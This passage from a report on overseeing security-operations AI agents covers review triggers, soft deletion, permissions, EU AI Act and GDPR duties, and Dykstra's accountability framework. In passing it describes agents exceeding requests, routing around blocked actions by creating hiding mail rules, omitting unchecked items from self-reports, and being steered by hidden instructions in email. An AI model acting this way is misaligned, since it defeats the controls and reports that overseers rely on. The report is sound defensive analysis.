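It is also unclear when the ETS is computed. The paper describes it as a signal used at decision time, but the paper's algorithm computes it after the system has simulated or executed the action. This is harmless after a simulation, but asking a person after a permanent deletion is what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control".

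One useful idea in the paper is a "fatigue budget", which limits how many escalations an analyst receives in a given period. Urgent cases go to the analyst at once, and the others wait for review in batches. If a request to delete something is waiting for review, the deletion has to wait too.

Fixed rules are better than a score for deciding when a destructive action needs review. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints, which always require review at a known step, from escalation, which depends on the agent's own assessment. A checkpoint for every permanent deletion, or for any deletion of mail from a known supplier, would have stopped the agent in the invoice case regardless of its confidence.

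### Protections that don't depend on understanding

Soft deletion, delays and narrow permissions limit the damage from a destructive action, whether a broad search, a hidden instruction or a misleading tool description caused it. They differ in how much they slow the response to an attack.

Soft deletion removes the phishing email from the inbox about as quickly as permanent deletion would, and the 37 invoices remain recoverable. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends recycle-bin deletion, drafts and dry runs where the task allows them. The main drawback is that the dangerous message still exists, so its recipient, or an attacker who controls the mailbox, may be able to restore it. Quarantine that only administrators can open reduces this risk. Soft deletion is also a poor fit when the aim is to destroy the data, for example after someone has sent medical records to the wrong people.

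A restore period is useful only if it lasts longer than people take to notice the mistake. If suppliers send reminders after 30 days, a 14-day period will end before anyone looks for the missing invoices. Telling the affected employees which messages the agent removed would help them notice sooner. Even restoring every message may not undo all the harm, such as a late payment. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats recovery as a neglected problem that needs its own methods alongside prevention.

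Delayed execution gives people time to object, but it can also expose more people to an attack. The fast-growing phishing activity that Microsoft described added about 35 targeted users a minute on average, so a ten-minute wait for approval would have exposed roughly 350 more people. The solution is to delay only the irreversible part. The agent can hide the messages immediately, and the mail system can purge them days later unless someone objects. Likewise, an agent can isolate an infected laptop at once but wait to delete its files until an analyst has looked at them.

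The system that performs the deletion should enforce the delay. In the PocketOS case, the hosting company's API had no confirmation step, and a confirmation step in the agent's harness would not have applied to a script or another program using the same credential.

Narrow permissions prevent some mistakes without anyone having to notice them. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) already do some of their oversight by setting limits before they hand over a task. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes three ways to limit an agent. Revocation removes a tool, fencing restricts the arguments a tool accepts, and write staging holds changes back before they take effect. For the mail agent, fencing could allow only soft deletion and at most 50 messages per run. The message limit has to cover the whole run,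 not just each call. A delegated token can carry the same restrictions to the mail system.

Narrow permissions can also reduce the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as one folder or one email domain. Participants chose this limited permission 46.3 percent of the time, about 3.5 times as often as they gave a tool unlimited permission in the ordinary version. ConLeash then allowed 41.9 percent of tool calls without asking again. The study had only 16 participants, so the exact rates are uncertain.

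Permissions can't express everything the analyst meant. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within the permitted workspace. For example, an agent with permission to soft-delete 50 messages could still remove 37 invoices that the analyst meant to keep. Agents also tend to try another method when an action is blocked, so an agent that can't delete a message might create a mail rule that hides it. Permissions therefore have to cover other tools with the same effect.

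A tight limit becomes a problem in a large attack. If a campaign reaches 5,000 mailboxes, an agent with a limit of 50 messages will stop almost immediately. A SOC can prepare for this with an emergency permission that lets a named analyst raise the agent's speed and volume limits for one campaign, for an hour. The permission covers only soft deletion, so the agent still can't delete anything permanently.

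## What laws and standards require records and explanations to show

An organisation mostly chooses its own approval screens, restore periods and logs. Laws set some minimum requirements, but fewer than vendors suggest on their compliance pages. In the EU, the AI Act's detailed logging rules don't apply yet and cover only high-risk systems. An agent that only removes phishing emails is probably not high-risk. Data protection law already applies, whatever the system's risk class.

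| Source | Status in October 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Binding | Personal data, with extra rights against some fully automated decisions |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding | Support for staff's understanding of any AI system they use |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs and human oversight of high-risk systems |
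| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally applies, probably with little effect yet | Explanations of some decisions based on high-risk systems |
| European Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | Draft, and not binding even when final | How to classify a system |
| NIST, ISO/IEC and cyber-agency documents | Voluntary | Agent identity, logging and safe deployment |

### Logs and oversight under the AI Act

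The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. A SOC that buys an agent is a deployer. If it builds its own, it may be both.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires logs of events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. It specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those fields include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

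Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the SOC may control only some of the logs, so the contract needs to cover the rest. Six months would be enough for the missing invoices, but some intrusions take longer to discover.

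Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are meant to make oversight possible, but experiments with agents suggest that people with good displays still miss many errors.

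Some compliance pages describe these duties as stricter than they are. SupraWall's *Annex III Category 2*, from a company that offers compliance templates, lists "tamper-evident" logging under Article 12 and states that a person must approve every physical action in critical infrastructure. Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence, and Article 14 requires the ability to intervene, not approval of each action. Another page, on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, attributes the six-month minimum to Article 26(5), which is about monitoring, and adds a one-year minimum for public authorities that isn't in the article. Tamper-evident logs and approval for destructive actions are still good practice, but a SOC should know when it is doing more than the law requires.

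The opposite criticism is that ordinary logs may record too little. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the invoice case, such a log would show the deletion but might not show that the analyst meant one email. The argument is reasonable as advice, but it relies on one interpretation of a broadly worded article, and no court has settled the question.

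### The 2026 delay

Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through the product laws in Annex I. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Existing systems get a further exemption. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rule suits a machine better than an agent, whose provider may replace the underlying AI model several times a year. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the AI model counts as a significant design change.

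The European Union's amendment also weakened the AI literacy duty, which already covers every SOC agent. Under the new Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use their systems, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A SOC could meet this duty with a training course, even if its analysts couldn't follow the agent's trace afterwards.

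### Whether a SOC agent is high-risk

According to the European Commission, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. An agent that investigates a company's email doesn't fit this description.

It is less clear whether security software inside a device counts as high-risk. Before the 2026 amendment, Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported that the Commission expected to treat AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. The amended Act excludes from the high-risk category products that need a third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety. That probably excludes many of these devices, but not, for example, a medical device whose failure could injure someone.

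A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas in Annex III:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Among the AI Act's high-risk categories, critical infrastructure seems the closest match for a SOC agent, but it covers only safety components. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so an agent that guards a cloud computing centre against phishing would not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives a fire alarm controller in such a centre as an example of a system that does.

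The exclusion has limits. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says that a system can be a safety component because its malfunction would endanger people or property, even if safety isn't its purpose. Suppose a water company's agent can cut any machine off from the network, including the one that controls chlorine levels. The recital points towards excluding the agent because it is there solely for cybersecurity, but the definition points towards including it because a mistaken isolation could make the water unsafe. A recital helps interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the company shouldn't rely on the recital alone.

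SOCs are more likely to overlook the employment area, which includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An agent that scores employees by how likely they are to steal data could fall within it, but one that reads staff email only to find phishing probably wouldn't. The Act exempts some minor uses within the eight areas, but the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that these exemptions don't cover systems that profile people.

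The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) doesn't settle these borderline cases. It states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Explanations under Article 86

*Article 86* of the AI Act, as reproduced on compliance-ai-h.pages.dev, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

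The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure systems. Even if the water company's agent were high-risk in that area, an employee whose account it disabled would not have this right. The employee might have it if the agent were high-risk because it monitored workers.

A person affected by today's systems probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, which the amendment didn't change because its delay covers only part of the Act. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act. This conclusion is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a court could read them differently.

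### When an account suspension falls under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* contrasts this with Article 86, which can also apply when a person takes part in the decision. Whether an agent's account suspension meets the GDPR's test depends on its effects and on who decided:

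| Suspension | Does Article 22 probably apply? |
|---|---|
| An agent disables an employee's account and the help desk restores it within an hour | No, because the effect is small |
| An agent blocks a customer's only payment account for weeks | Yes |
| An analyst reviews the evidence and then suspends the account | No, because a person decided |
| An analyst approves every suspension the agent proposes without looking | Possibly, because the review is only formal |

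The last row follows from C-634/21, a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply to a suspension that a person approves by clicking a button.

Where Article 22 applies, the organisation needs a legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent, a law that authorises the decision, or a contract for which the decision is necessary. If it relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

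The Court explained what this information must contain in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

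Such an explanation for an account suspension might be: "We blocked your account because someone signed in from Brazil ten minutes after you signed in from Berlin, using a new device. If the second sign-in had come from your registered phone, we would not have blocked it." The customer can understand this and dispute it. But the word "actually" in the ruling makes it risky to rely on the agent's own account of its reasons. The organisation could test the claim about the registered phone by rerunning the case with the device changed.

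A company may worry that the explanation would help attackers avoid detection. The Court dealt with a related objection about trade secrets by requiring the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The 412 deleted emails raise a different GDPR duty. Deleting an email is unlikely to be a significant decision about a person, but accidentally destroying personal data is a data breach, and some of the 37 invoices may contain names and bank details. Article 33 requires the organisation to document the facts of any breach, its effects and the remedial action. The organisation must also notify the authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The duty to document is probably the clearest legal duty to keep a record in the invoice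 case, and it applies whether an agent or a person deleted the emails.

### Standards and advice

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposed a project on how organisations can identify agents, limit their authority and link their actions to the people behind them. NIST asked for comments by April. A concept paper comes early in NIST's process, so a vendor can't meaningfully claim to comply with one.

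The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging that reached the draft stage in 2025. International standards are voluntary, but if the European Commission cites a European version of one in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow that version are presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers.

In 2026, cyber agencies including those of Australia, the US and the UK published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. In the invoice case, that advice would favour soft deletion. The guidance is not legally binding, but an organisation that ignored it might find that decision harder to defend after an incident.

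### Accountable partial understanding

Most of these rules leave open how much an organisation must understand before it lets an agent act. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the premise that nobody fully understands such systems. Organisations also rely on colleagues they don't fully understand, but a colleague can be questioned and sanctioned, and often admits to being unsure. An agent works faster than reviewers can follow, and an attacker can steer it with a sentence in an email. Dykstra therefore sets six conditions that make partial understanding accountable. Here they are with examples from the invoice case:

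| Condition | What the SOC would record or provide |
|---|---|
| Limited scope and stated assumptions | "This covers messages found by one search. We assume that every match is phishing." |
| Evidence that others can inspect | The mail system's log and a saved list of the 412 messages |
| Assigned responsibility | The person who allowed permanent deletion and the person who accepted the assumption |
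| Visible unknowns | "The model received 50 of the 412 messages. Nobody has checked the other 362." |
| Ability to act | A restore deadline, and a contact for employees who are missing mail |
| Maintenance over time | A new review when the model, deletion tool or search changes |

The list of unknowns would have been the most useful safeguard here, provided that it had consequences. Dykstra proposes that a recorded unknown should be able to trigger more tests or reduce the agent's authority. For example, a rule could allow only soft deletion while any message remained unchecked. The harness should count the unchecked messages itself, because the agent could leave them out of its own list. Dykstra also wants the check on an action to be independent of the agent, and warns that two models with the same prompts, tools and data aren't really independent.

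Dykstra mainly argues that security needs "not explainable AI but justifiable security action". An explanation counts only if it leads to evidence that someone can inspect, suits the reader's role and states its limits. By this standard, an analyst could use the links and senders in the 375 phishing messages to justify deleting them, without knowing anything about the model's internal activity. No such evidence would justify deleting the 37 invoices, however clearly the agent explained the deletion.

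This is a good standard for deciding whether to allow an action, but a less complete guide to preventing the next mistake, because a justified deletion can still come from an unsafe method, such as matching on subject lines alone. Dykstra partly addresses this by asking that systems keep the inputs, assumptions and rejected alternatives behind each action, which would give an investigator possible causes to test.

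### Two measures and what remains untested

Dykstra proposes two measures to check whether the conditions hold in practice. One, evidence linkage, is whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person. Suppose the SOC's report makes four claims: the analyst asked for a removal, rule 12 allowed it, the mail system deleted 412 messages, and all of them were phishing. If only the first three can be traced this way, linkage is three out of four. A percentage alone would not show that the untraced claim is the one that matters, so the SOC should also check which claims lack support.

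Invalidation latency is how long the system takes to detect that an earlier understanding no longer applies. Suppose an update at 09:00 changes the deletion tool's default from soft to permanent, and the system suspends the old approval at 15:00. The latency is six hours, and every deletion in that time relied on an outdated approval. A SOC could measure this by making the change in a test mailbox. Dykstra suggests similar tests with missing logs, altered prompts and changed permissions.

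Dykstra gives no formula, target or results from a working system for either measure, calls the proposal a framework rather than a completed method, and acknowledges that such measures are hard to put into practice. Dykstra presents the six conditions as necessary but doesn't claim that meeting them guarantees security. The paper also leaves open who should combine the partial knowledge of vendors, analysts and managers, and how to protect the new records from attackers.

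The effect on people is untested too. Analysts already work through long queues, and they might skip a list of unknowns attached to every alert. An experiment could give analysts the same proposed deletions with and without the list, then compare how many wrong deletions they stop and how many correct ones they delay.
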